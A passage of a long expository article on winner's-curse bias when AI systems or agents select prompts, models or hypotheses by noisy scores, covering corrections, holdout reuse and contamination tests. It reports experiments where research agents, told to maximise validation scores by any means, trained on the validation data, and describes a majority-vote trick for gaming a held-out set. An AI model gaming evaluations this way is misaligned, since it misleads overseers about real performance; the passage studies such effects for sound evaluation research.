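Researchers who tune a model's prompt on a benchmark and report the top score have the same problem. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, argue for evaluating the whole procedure by estimating the score someone should expect on new questions if they repeated the search with the same budget and deployed the result. Their method, SIREN, starts with a fixed shortlist of candidates and a pool of questions that the search did not use. It splits the pool in two, weights the candidates by their scores on one part, and evaluates the weighted mixture on the other. It then averages the results over ten such splits.

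Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with eleven models and two search methods. The top score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it. In 44 comparisons using random search on mathematics, the top score correctly indicated whether tuning had beaten the default prompt only 21 times, while SIREN did so 42 times.

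This comparison favours SIREN because the reference value uses SIREN's own weighting. That weighting is very even, with a candidate at 40% accuracy getting only about 1.1 times the weight of one at 30%. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average, so the score of a winner that is truly better than average also appears inflated. Another of the study's baselines better estimates how much of the top score was luck. It is calculated by repeatedly picking the best candidate on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half. The top score exceeded this baseline by 0.7 to 0.9 points for every combination of subject and search method.

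The top score on a leaderboard is inflated in the same way, although the models come from many developers. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the inflation from the leaderboard's results. They draw a random sample of the benchmark's tasks, rank the models on it, and measure how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds that model's score on the full benchmark. The average excess over thousands of samples, rescaled for the smaller number of tasks, is the correction to the top score. Each sample has to contain fewer tasks than the benchmark (about 270 for a benchmark of 500), because with full-size samples the method tends to treat small accidental gaps between models as real.

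In a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of the 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%. The correction lowers both to 78.3%. That 0.9-point difference is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score during 2025. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the winner's score ranged from 0.09 points on a benchmark with 988 tasks to 3.86 points on one with 50.

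To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The method corrects only for luck in the choice of tasks. It cannot detect models that have seen the test questions, developers who submit many versions and publish the best, or a judge that consistently favours certain answers.

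Corrections based on resampling can also overcorrect. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of how to correct for selection in randomised experiments, found that the more aggressive versions pushed the winner's estimate below its true value when candidates were nearly tied. When one option was clearly best, the uncorrected score was often the most accurate, because a correction added more noise than it removed.

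### Shrinkage

The overstatement formula also suggests correcting individual scores by multiplying each candidate's distance from the average by $h^2$. Statisticians call this shrinkage. In the example with four candidates, a measured lead of 6.5 points shrinks to 0.65.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, applied the idea to business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and choose the highest. With three equally good options, the winner's estimate is on average 0.85 standard errors too high. When the options are one standard error apart, the best one wins 73% of the time, but the winner's estimate is still 0.54 standard errors too high on average. A candidate's score can therefore be inflated even when it is probably the right choice. The 2006 paper gave the
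 inflation in this second case as 0.22 standard errors because of a mistake in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

Shrinkage requires an estimate of how much true values vary. Companies that test many changes to their websites can make this estimate from past experiments. In *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2019) randomly split the users in each of 1,026 such experiments into two halves, then checked the 168 experiments that looked promising in the first half against the second. Large effects held up well, but small ones mostly vanished. Multiplying every effect by the same $h^2$ would have shrunk the large ones too much, because very good changes are more common than a normal distribution predicts.

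Tweedie's formula avoids assuming a normal distribution of true values. Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examined it as a correction for exactly this kind of selection. If $z$ is an estimate divided by its standard error, and $p(z)$ is the distribution of such estimates across all candidates, the expected true value is

$$E(\mu \mid z) = z + \frac{d}{dz}\log p(z)$$

In the upper tail, candidates become rarer as $z$ increases, so the second term is negative and lowers the winner's estimated value. If the tail thins out slowly, the correction is small. If the true values do follow a normal distribution around zero, the formula reduces to multiplying the score by $h^2$.

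The method is useful because it estimates $p(z)$ from the observed scores alone, without requiring the distribution of true values. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes its use in genetic studies that test huge numbers of variants at once. But a loop that proposes four candidates per round has far too few scores to estimate the slope of a distribution's tail.

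### Does a Bayesian need to correct for selection?

Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible true values, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out that the posterior already takes all the data into account, so it cannot matter whether the analyst chose the quantity in advance or because its estimate was the highest. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) quotes his conclusion that "no further adjustment for selection is required".

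*A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's* (Senn, 2008) illustrates this with a simulation of drug screening. Each run had ten drugs, and the noise variance was four times the variance of the true effects, so $h^2$ was 0.2. Senn picked a random drug in 500 runs and the best-looking drug in another 500, then plotted true effects against measured ones. The slopes were 0.19 and 0.20, so a drug that measures 5 units above average is truly about 1 unit above it, whether it was the best of ten or the only one tested.

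The argument is correct and consistent with the overstatement formula. The number of candidates affects how high the winner is likely to score, but once the score is known, shrinking it by $h^2$ gives the right estimate for any number of candidates. The disagreement is therefore about where the prior comes from.

Senn's simulation works because the analyst knows the exact distribution from which the drugs came, so the other nine results provide no information about the winner. The other results are informative when, in another case Senn considers, the drugs belong to the same chemical family and the family's average effect is unknown. Suppose the winner measures 3 and the rest average 1, with a noise variance half as large as the total prior variance. Treating the drugs as independent gives an estimate of 2 for the winner. If drugs in a family all have the same true effect, the estimate falls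 to about 1.3 with five drugs and 1.0 with a hundred. The measurements alone cannot settle which prior is right. As Senn (2012) puts it in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, priors that are vague about an effect are "infinitely informative about themselves", and checking one empirically could take hundreds of known true effects.

An AI system that scores its own proposals rarely knows the true effects of even a few of them. Its log contains only measured effects, and if the judge shares the proposer's mistakes, a prior fitted to the log will include them. Hu and Tang got their priors from pilot runs that scored every candidate on hundreds of held-out items, and even this was not always enough. On GSM8K, where the prior came from a single run, the pilot-based rule ended 5.7 points behind simple acceptance. A prior from a different task protected single decisions against some bad changes,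 but worked no better than an ordinary significance test. In three exploratory runs on TREC with 64 items, a loop that estimated the prior from its own history ended 6.2 points behind.

Dawid's argument also assumes that the analyst has all the data. If an agent tests one hypothesis on ten datasets and reports only the best result, a posterior based on that result will be too optimistic even with a perfect prior. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) gives a similar example of a company that estimates the effect of a change using only the experiments that met its launch criteria. A reader who has only the final report of an automated search usually doesn't have all the data either.

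Scoring a few fresh items is often easier than finding a trustworthy prior. Hu and Tang compared the options on 151 runs with 16-item selection sets, in which the average real gain was 6.2 points. The gains reported by the loops were 10.8 points too high on average. Shrinking each accepted change by an $h^2$ estimated from the log removed nearly all of this average bias, but individual estimates were typically off by 10.7 points. The shrunken estimates were too low on TREC, where the first rewrites brought large real gains, and too high on the other two tasks.

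Hu and Tang then scored only the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items not used in selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop had used to choose candidates. The average bias disappeared, and the typical error fell to 5.7 points, which is still nearly as large as the average gain. Doubling the number of items to 128 reduced the error to 4.4 points, but reliably detecting a gain of a few points would take several hundred items.

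## Keeping evaluation data away from the proposer

Scoring the winner on fresh items removes the luck from its score, but only if those items had no influence on which candidate won. The simplest way to ensure this is to set some data aside before the search begins. This works well for a single test, but much less well when a system repeatedly uses the same held-out set.

### Split, freeze, test once

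Data splitting is an old technique, which the statistician David Cox analysed in 1975. It has four steps:

1. Before anyone looks at the data, divide them at random into two parts.
2. Let the proposer and the judge use the first part however they like.
3. Write down the winning hypothesis and the exact test, and change nothing after that.
4. Run the test once on the second part and report the result, whatever it is.

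If the hypothesis depends only on the first part of the data, an ordinary confidence interval computed from the second part has its stated coverage, however the search worked. When the first part is kept fixed and the second is drawn repeatedly, the hypothesis stays the same, and a 95% interval contains the true value in 95% of the draws. This is true for every possible first part, and therefore on average over all of them.

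The cost is precision. An interval from half of the data is $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, times as wide as one from all of it. The search also has less data to go on, so it picks a slightly worse candidate on average. Suppose sixteen candidates have a true spread of 2 points, and scoring them on all the data would leave 1 point of noise. The overstatement formula then gives the winner's expected true lead over the average candidate for each split:

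| Share of data used for choosing | Winner's true lead (points) | Standard error of its held-out score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 1.1 |

Using all the data for choosing would raise the lead only to 3.2 points and leave nothing to test it on. The lead is largest relative to its standard error when about 30% of the data goes to choosing. The best share rises towards 50% as scores get noisier, but never exceeds it under the formula's assumptions. Machine-learning projects usually hold back much less than half, because they also need data to train the model.

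Splitting the data again after a disappointing result doesn't give a second chance. By then somebody has seen results from every row.

### Data that cannot be split by rows

A random split is valid only if the rows are independent. If a medical dataset has ten records for each patient, a random split puts the same patients on both sides, so each patient's records have to stay together. Forecasting data need a split by date, with the latest years held back. Russo and Zou (2016) point out in *How much does your data exploration overfit?* that for some time series and networks, it is not clear how to create a separate validation set.

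Splitting by rows also fails when the hypothesis is about how to group the rows. Biologists measure the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells, sort similar cells into clusters, and test which genes differ between the clusters. The clustering algorithm separates cells by their differences, so it will produce groups that differ even if all the cells are of one type. When Neufeld and colleagues simulated data with no real groups, ordinary 90% intervals for such a difference contained the true value only 37% of the time. Holding back half of the cells doesn't solve this, because those cells have no cluster labels, and assigning them would require the same gene activity data that the test compares.

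Data thinning splits each measurement instead. Suppose a cell has a count of 20 for some gene. The analyst assigns each of the 20 to one of two new datasets by coin flip. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent random events, the two new counts are independent even though they come from the same cell. The analyst can then cluster the cells on one dataset and test the genes on the other.

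Normally distributed scores can be thinned too. If a score $X$ has a known standard error $\sigma$, draw random noise $W$ with the same standard deviation and compute

$$X_1 = X + W, \qquad X_2 = X - W$$

The covariance of $X + W$ and $X - W$ is the variance of $X$ minus the variance of $W$. These variances are equal, so the covariance is zero, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. Both have the same expected value as $X$ and a standard error of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, the same as an estimate from half of the data.

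This lets an analyst hold out some information for evaluation even when only the scores remain. In the earlier example of sixteen equally good instructions, the analyst could choose the instruction with the highest $X_1$ and report its $X_2$. The expected value of the reported score would then be the correct 60% instead of 68.7%, but its standard error would be 6.9 points instead of 4.9.

Thinning only works if the analyst assumes the right distribution. If the real noise is larger than assumed, the covariance between the two halves is positive, so they share some noise and the winner's score is inflated again. Gene counts often vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, so thinning them as Poisson counts can cause this problem.

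### What a series of scores reveals

The usual problem is that the system consults its held-out set many times. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, list common reasons for this, such as tuning a model's settings, choosing its input variables and deciding when to stop training. Once the results influence what the system does next, it is using the held-out set for selection.

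Repeated testing on the same held-out set can make the evaluation much less reliable, even if the proposer sees only scores. Suppose the set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the proposer knows none of the answers. It submits 100 sets of random answers, which score around 50% with a standard error of 1.6 points. The best of them will score about 54%.

The proposer can score higher by combining the sets of answers. It reverses the answers in every set that scored below 50%, then answers each question by majority vote. Each set now agrees with the correct answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The expected score is about 60%, or 71% with 500 sets, but accuracy on new questions is still 50%.

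An ordinary correction for multiple tests would cover the best of the 100 original sets, which were all fixed before any scores came back, but not the majority vote, which depends on those scores. Dwork and colleagues call this kind of analysis adaptive. An AI agent that uses its latest score to decide what to try next is adaptive at every step, even if it isn't trying to game the test.

### A limit on the bias

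Russo and Zou found a limit on the bias that applies to any way of choosing, adaptive or not. Suppose there are $K$ possible candidates. Candidate $i$ has a score $\phi_i$ with expected value $\mu_i$, and its noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $T$ be the candidate that the search picks. The mutual information $I(T;\phi)$ measures how much the choice depends on the random variation in the scores, and is zero if it doesn't depend on it at all. The average bias then satisfies

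$$\left|E[\phi_T-\mu_T]\right| \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,I(T;\phi)}$$

To derive this, let $\Delta_i$ be the average noise in candidate $i$'s score in the cases where the search picks it. If the search favours lucky scores, the distribution of $\phi_i$ in those cases is shifted upwards by $\Delta_i$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and a shift of $\Delta_i$ requires a divergence of at least $\Delta_i^2/2\sigma^2$. The mutual information is at least as large as the average of these divergences over the search's choices:

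$$I(T;\phi) \ge \frac{E[\Delta_T^2]}{2\sigma^2}$$

Rearranging shows that the root-mean-square of $\Delta_T$ is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2I}$. An average can't exceed the root-mean-square, so the same limit applies to the average bias.

With $K$ candidates, the mutual information is at most $\ln K$. For sixteen candidates, this limits the bias to $2.35\sigma$, while the exact bias is $1.77\sigma$ if all of them are equally good. In the example with instructions, the limit is 11.5 points and the actual inflation is 8.7 points.

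$K$ has to include every result the search could have ended with, even those it never computed. Because the limit grows with the square root of $\log K$, a rough count is often enough. The simulated dataset in *p-hacking-skills* allows 25,920 defensible analyses, and choosing among all of them can add at most $4.5\sigma$ on average. Adaptive searches can have far more possible results. In the majority-vote example, each of the 100 sets could be kept or reversed, so there are $2^{100}$ possible votes and the limit is 18.6 points. The actual inflation was about 10 points.

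The mutual information can also be much smaller than $\ln K$, for instance when one candidate is far better than the rest. Picking at random from the top four of sixteen, instead of always taking the best, lowers the limit from $2.35\sigma$ to $1.67\sigma$. If the data are normally distributed, an analyst can keep only the most variable measurements and still estimate their averages without bias, because the sample average and sample variance are independent. The mutual information is zero when a held-out set is used only once.

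The limit applies to the average over many datasets, so a single result can be further off. It also does not cover shared error, because it applies to the gap between the winner's score and the score the same judge would give the winner on unlimited fresh data.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

When a system consults the data repeatedly, the information it gains adds up. Adding noise to every answer can slow this down. Russo and Zou show that with suitable noise, the error of the $k$-th answer grows no faster than $k^{1/4}$, while without noise it can grow as fast as $\sqrt{k}$. Ignoring constants, that is a factor of 10 instead of 100 after 10,000 questions.

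Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, Thresholdout, adds noise and also reveals almost nothing about the held-out set in most of its answers. The proposer has full access to its training data but can use the held-out set only through a program. For each hypothesis, the program compares the average score on the training data with the average on the held-out set. If the two are close, the program only confirms this. If they are far apart, the proposer has overfitted, meaning that its hypothesis fits quirks of the training data. The program then returns the held-out score with noise added. The number of hypotheses the program can check grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of overfitted ones grows no faster than the square of that size.

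*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a simpler method for machine-learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The method stores each team's best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a set margin, it publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it shows the old score again.

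This protects the data because it limits how much a team can learn. With a margin of one percentage point, a score can improve at most about 100 times, however many submissions the team makes. The full sequence of feedback a team receives can therefore be encoded in a limited number of bits, $B$, so at most $2^B$ sequences are possible. Each one determines the team's next submission, so it is enough to correct for $2^B$ hypotheses that could all have been listed in advance. The majority-vote trick fails against a Ladder with a five-point margin because random answers will rarely beat the first submission by that much, so the team learns almost nothing.

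With $k$ submissions and $n$ held-out items, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, while an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with $\sqrt{k}$. Blum and Hardt also replayed submissions from a real Kaggle competition. The Ladder's rankings differed from the ordinary ones by no more than chance would explain, so teams acting in good faith would have lost little.

The guarantee weakens if one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of held-out data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If ten agents each had their own Ladder and shared what they learned, they would need about ten times as much data. Sending all their submissions to a single Ladder avoids this increase.

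### Research agents with one bit of feedback

Such a restriction would be of little use if agents needed detailed scores to make progress. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested whether they do, using agents based on Claude Opus that trained other models on eight datasets, ranging from census records and film reviews to image generation and language modelling. Each agent repeatedly changed its training program and submitted the resulting model for scoring on a validation set, used as the selection set. Some agents saw the score, while others saw only one bit indicating whether the new model was better than the best one so far. The researchers measured real performance on a held-out set that no agent could access.

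On all eight datasets, agents that received one bit of feedback did as well as agents that received full scores, or slightly better. Most useful changes were apparently large enough that the exact score did not matter.

The one-bit version also gives a confidence interval that remains valid after the search. Bertran and colleagues allowed at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, and fixed both limits in advance. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the next $j-1$ improvements can occur in $N_j=\binom{49}{j-1}$ different patterns. With $n$ validation items and an error probability of $\delta_j$ for the $j$-th improvement, its score is within

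$$\varepsilon_j=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}$$

of the true value. For 5,000 items and 95% confidence overall, this is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 points at the seventh, when there are about 14 million possible patterns. On the five classification tasks, a tighter formula and mostly larger validation sets brought the margins down to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The actual differences between validation and held-out scores were at most 1.9 points.

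These margins depend heavily on the number of items. With 256 items, as in Hu and Tang's larger selection sets, the same formula gives 10 to 21 points. With 16 items, the margin is already 42 points at the first improvement, which is too large to be useful.

Bertran and colleagues' other experiment limited how much information could leave the search. A second agent read the log and summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens (word fragments). A fresh agent then received this summary and the training data, but no validation data, and tried to reproduce the result. A summary that short can convey choices such as a type of network and a learning rate, but not the quirks of thousands of validation items. If the fresh agent does equally well, the strategy probably didn't depend on those quirks.

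The fresh agents came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, at 38 of the 41 points where the original agent had improved. With a blank summary, they reached only about the level of the original agent's first attempt, so the later gains came from the summary. In one language-modelling run, the summary still worked at 16 tokens but failed at 8, when details such as the batch size no longer fitted.

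This evidence is mostly empirical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation items, the formal margin for a 32-token summary is about 20 points, because it must cover every possible string of tokens. The margin also applies only to the fresh agent's model, not to the original.

Bertran and colleagues deliberately induced overfitting to check that compression would expose it. They gave agents the validation items with their answers and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. On several tasks they also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. The agents soon began training on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. Fresh agents given 128-token summaries fell more than 5% short of the original score at all 38, and at 6 of the other 64. As a test for overfitting, this had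 a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 91%.

But these agents were cheating blatantly. Inflation below 5% would pass the test, and the winner's curse is usually smaller than that when the validation set is large. If untouched data exist, scoring the winner on them is simpler and more sensitive. Compression is most useful when the search has already used all the evaluation data.

### Why research agents pick the wrong model

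Bertran and colleagues' agents hardly overfitted under normal conditions, but earlier research agents seemed to overfit badly. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, studied agents on MLE-bench, a set of past Kaggle competitions in which an agent earns a medal if its final model would have placed high enough. The agents searched for 24 hours, guided by validation scores, and submitted the model with the highest score. For AIDE, the leading agent at the time, the medal rate implied by validation scores kept rising during the search, while the real rate levelled off and then fell slightly.

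The agents often found a better model than the one they submitted. Picking the final model by its test score instead raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. This overstates how much a better selection method could gain, because the best test score is partly luck.

In *AIRA2*, several of the same researchers (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) looked into the cause. They first reproduced the problem with agents that split the data themselves and reported their own validation scores. They then fixed one split for the whole search, using 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for picking the final model. A separate program calculated the scores, and the agents never saw the labels in the last two parts.

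The table gives the agents' average position on the competition leaderboards, where 100 is first place. The standard errors are about 4 points.

| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' own splits and scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed split, hidden answers, separate scoring | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With the fixed split, performance no longer declined. Picking the final model on the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as picking it on untouched data. If the agents had been overfitting the search data, models picked that way should have become worse over time, but they kept improving. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy and inconsistent evaluation, not from memorising data. Some candidates had been scored on easier splits, and bugs had given others perfect scores.

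This is still the winner's curse, because a poor candidate can win by being scored on an easy split. When all candidates share a split, its difficulty mostly cancels out of the comparison. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from fixing the split and how much from taking the scoring away from the agents. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also expect that real overfitting may appear when agents have more computing power.

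Validation scores remain an unreliable way to compare newer agents. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), models improve AI systems over repeated attempts. GPT-5.6-Sol reached 59.2% on validation questions for the AIME, a mathematics competition, but 50.8% on the 2026 competition, where GLM-5.2 scored 63.3%. GPT-6-Astra had the best validation score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, but scored 13.5% on the test set, compared with 22.4% for Kimi-K3. Inflation doesn't explain all of these differences. The AIME has only 30 questions a year, so luck also affects the test scores, and the questions can be harder in some years than in others.

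### When reusing a test set is safe

Machine-learning researchers had a similar worry about their own benchmarks, which thousands of people had reused for years. Bertran and colleagues summarise two tests of this worry from 2019. In one, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models scored noticeably lower on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets mostly carried over to the new ones. The other study compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little overfitting.

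Several explanations are possible. Many models make nearly the same predictions, so a thousand submissions may amount to far fewer distinct candidates. A score also reveals less about the correct answers when each question has many options. And researchers mostly try well-known ideas, unlike someone running the majority-vote trick.

Agents can expect similar results if they also have thousands of evaluation items, a separate program that returns only scores, and strategies that someone could describe in a sentence or two. Even then, the history gives more reason to trust the ranking of models than their scores, because the scores fell on new images.

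Other cases give less reason for optimism. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 items, the reported gains were far above the real ones, even though the proposer never saw the selection items. An agent that can open the answer file may train on it, as Bertran and colleagues' agents did, though it is unclear from that experiment whether the access or the aggressive prompt was responsible. A long prompt or program, unlike a short recipe, has room for special cases that fit individual test items.

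### Pretraining as a first look at the data

All of these methods assume that the proposer has learned about the evaluation data only through the search. But a language model may have read the data before the search began, when its developer trained it on text from the internet, and no log of the search will show this.

The model may have memorised the answers to a benchmark, which raises its scores directly. Having read papers about a dataset can inflate scores less obviously. Suppose an agent receives a well-known survey, proposes a hypothesis using a random half of the responses, and tests it once on the other half. If the hypothesis came from a published analysis of the whole survey, it was already based partly on the second half, so any accidental pattern the paper reported is likely to show up again in the test. The mutual information between the choice of hypothesis and the held-out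 scores is then above zero, even though the split looks clean.

Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to think that memory did not drive their results. The agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, and very short summaries stopped working. They also banned pretrained models on tasks such as ImageNet, since those models might have seen the validation images. But even if the agents improved gradually, memory could still have raised every score from the first attempt onwards. Comparing the agents with a fresh copy of the same model can't reveal this, because the copy has the same memory.

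One test for memorisation uses the order of a benchmark's items, which is usually arbitrary. A model that was not trained on the file should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. A tester can compute the model's probability for the published order and for 99 random shuffles. If the published order has the highest probability, the p-value is 1 in 100. The test requires access to the model's probabilities, and it can miss a model trained only on a paraphrase or a discussion of the items.

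For a scientific dataset, the tester can shuffle the outcome variable, which destroys any real relationship between it and the other variables, and run the agent again. If the agent still proposes the published finding, it is probably relying on memory, or at least on general knowledge of the subject, rather than on the data. Changing the variable names as well helps show whether the agent recognised the dataset.

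A tester can also compare a model's scores on items published before and after its training data ends. A lower score on the newer items suggests contamination, but those items may just be harder. Testing an older model, trained before either set appeared, can help show which explanation is right. If its score drops by the same amount, the newer items are probably harder.

None of these tests can prove that a model has not seen the data. The safest held-out set is data that did not exist when the developer trained the model, such as next year's survey or results from a new experiment. Anyone assessing a result therefore also needs the record to show when the model's training data ends and when the evaluation data first became public.

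## Correcting an interval or p-value when no fresh data are left

Sometimes an analyst can't collect new data or hold any back, for example because an agent has already explored the whole survey or because there are only 46 countries to compare. The analyst can then keep the reported result but widen its confidence interval, or raise its p-value, by enough to account for the search over hypotheses. The method depends on whether the analyst has a complete list of the candidate hypotheses, the exact rule that selected the reported one, or only a copy of the agent that selected it.

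### Intervals that cover every candidate at once

The simplest correction is to replace the candidates' intervals with wider ones, called simultaneous intervals, that probably all contain their true values at the same time. The winner's interval therefore probably contains its true value, whichever candidate wins and however the system chose it.

The Bonferroni correction is the best-known way to construct simultaneous confidence intervals. With $K$ candidates, it gives each interval an error probability of $0.05/K$ instead of 0.05. The probability that at least one interval misses its true value is then at most the sum of these, which is 0.05. The equivalent correction for p-values multiplies each one by $K$.

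With sixteen candidates, the Bonferroni interval extends 2.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, instead of the usual 1.96. It extends 4.06 with a thousand candidates and 4.76 with the 25,920 analyses in *p-hacking-skills*. Because the interval widens so slowly as the count grows, a rough count is enough here too.

The list is harder to supply because, like the count in Russo and Zou's limit, it has to cover everything the system could have reported, and someone has to settle it before seeing the data. An agent that invents analyses as it goes has no such list. The Bonferroni correction also ignores how similar the candidates are, so a thousand nearly identical analyses need the same correction as a thousand unrelated ones.

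### When the wrong candidate wins

The Bonferroni correction guarantees unconditional coverage, which is an average over all the candidates that might win. Conditional coverage is stricter because the interval must contain the true value in 95% of the cases where candidate A wins, in 95% of the cases where candidate B wins, and so on. An interval that meets this requirement is called a selective interval.

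Neufeld and colleagues show the difference by simulating 2,000 datasets. In each, one candidate has a true value of 4, the others have a true value of 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. They then compute 90% intervals for the highest scorer in each dataset.

| Coverage of a 90% interval | Bonferroni | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| All datasets | 98.3% | 85.2% |
| Good candidate won | 100% | 93.6% |
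| Another candidate won | 81.1% | 0% |

The good candidate won about 91% of the time, and these cases raise the Bonferroni average. A candidate with a true value of 0 has to be very lucky to beat the good one, and the same luck pushes its interval away from 0. The ordinary interval missed 0 every time this happened.

Neufeld and colleagues argue that conditional coverage is the right goal. If a government adopts the policy that did best in a trial, Bonferroni intervals are overconfident precisely when that policy is the wrong choice. They accept that others may disagree, and that conditional coverage can be so demanding that almost no result is significant. Unconditional coverage may be enough for someone who handles thousands of reports and cares about the overall error rate. A reader with a single surprising report has more reason to want conditional coverage, because a surprising result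 often came out best by chance.

### A selective interval, step by step

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the winner scored 2.5. The ordinary 95% interval for the winner's true value is [0.54, 4.46].

To win, the candidate had to beat the runner-up's score, $l$. A selective interval therefore compares the winner's score only with other scores above $l$. If its true value is $\mu$, the probability of scoring at least $y$, given that it won, is

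$$P_\mu(Y\ge y \mid Y>l)=\frac{1-\Phi(y-\mu)}{1-\Phi(l-\mu)}$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The 95% selective interval consists of all values of $\mu$ for which this probability is between 2.5% and 97.5%.

If the runner-up scored 0, the interval is about [0.35, 4.46], almost the same as the ordinary one. A candidate with a true value of 2 or 3 would nearly always score above 0, so the condition rules out very little. But if the runner-up scored 2.0, the interval is about [−5.0, 4.3].

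The lower end is so low because the formula divides by the probability of winning, so it depends only on how scores are distributed among wins, however unlikely a win was. A true value of −5 looks absurd because a candidate with that value would score above 2.0 about once in a trillion tries, but about 2.5% of those wins would have scores of 2.5 or more. With a true value of 0, 27% of wins would.

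When the top two scores are close, selection uses up most of the information in the winning score and leaves only the margin over the runner-up. Narrow margins are common among lucky winners of any quality. Far in the tail of a normal distribution, a lucky winner's margin $d$ is roughly exponentially distributed, so the probability of a margin of at least $d$ is about $e^{-d(l-\mu)}$. Setting this to 2.5% puts the lower end of the interval about $3.7/d$ below the runner-up's score. If the runner-up had scored 2.4, the interval would be about [−34, 3.5]. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that the average width of such intervals is infinite.

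The method also needs a formula for the selection rule. In 2016, Jason Lee and colleagues derived one for the lasso, a common method of choosing variables for a regression, assuming normally distributed data. Other researchers have since done the same for clustering and decision trees, but each new rule requires its own derivation. Fithian, Sun and Taylor proposed simulation as an alternative, but it doesn't always work and tends to be slow. The method can't correct for exploration that nobody recorded.

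### Compromises between the two

The economists Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey combined the two approaches in *Inference on Winners* (2024). Their hybrid method starts with a very cautious simultaneous interval, such as one with 99.5% coverage. It then does the selective calculation assuming the true value lies inside that interval, at a slightly stricter level to keep the total error probability at 5%. The lower end of the final interval therefore can't fall below the lower end of the simultaneous one. The table compares the methods for a winner that scored 2.5, assuming sixteen candidates.

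| 95% interval | Runner-up scored 2.0 | Runner-up scored 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | [0.54, 4.46] | [0.54, 4.46] |
| Bonferroni | [−0.46, 5.46] | [−0.46, 5.46] |
| Selective | [−5.0, 4.3] | [0.35, 4.46] |
| Hybrid | [−1.1, 4.4] | [0.31, 4.50] |

The hybrid interval is about as long as the selective one when one candidate clearly wins, and much shorter when the top candidates are close. But its 95% guarantee is only unconditional, like Bonferroni's.

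Adding a little noise to the scores before choosing the winner also narrows the selective interval, and keeps conditional coverage. The analyst picks the candidate with the highest noisy score, then computes the interval from that candidate's original score. Because the original score no longer has to exceed a sharp cutoff, more of its information remains available for the interval. With noise half as large as the measurement noise, and a runner-up whose noisy score was 2.0, the lower end of the interval rises from −5.0 to about −1.7. The added noise makes the choice of winner slightly worse.

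Neufeld and colleagues tested this idea on decision trees that sort data into groups, with the goal of estimating each group's average. Ordinary selective intervals allowed the most accurate grouping but were sometimes extremely wide when the signal was weak. Adding noise avoided this problem and gave shorter intervals than data splitting for the same grouping accuracy. Data splitting discards any information about the winner that remains in the half used for selection. Adding noise makes use of that information, as does data carving, a related method that selects on part of the data and then computes a selective interval from all of it.

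### Adaptive searches with a known rule

The worked example assumes that someone scored every candidate once. Many automated searches instead use each result to decide what to try next. *Post-ADC Inference* (Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) extends selective intervals to these searches. For example, a program might search for the best settings for a chemical process, and an analyst might then compare the region of settings with the highest average result to the region with the lowest. The same measurements determined where the program looked, which regions the analyst compared, and how large the difference was.

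The method corrects for all of this by varying the measured difference between the two regions while holding the rest of the data fixed. For each value, it checks whether the program would have made the same choices at every step and the analyst would have compared the same regions. The values that meet both conditions form one or more ranges, and the method computes the p-value from a normal distribution restricted to those ranges. This is feasible for two widely used search programs because each of their choices can be written as a set of linear inequalities in the measurements.

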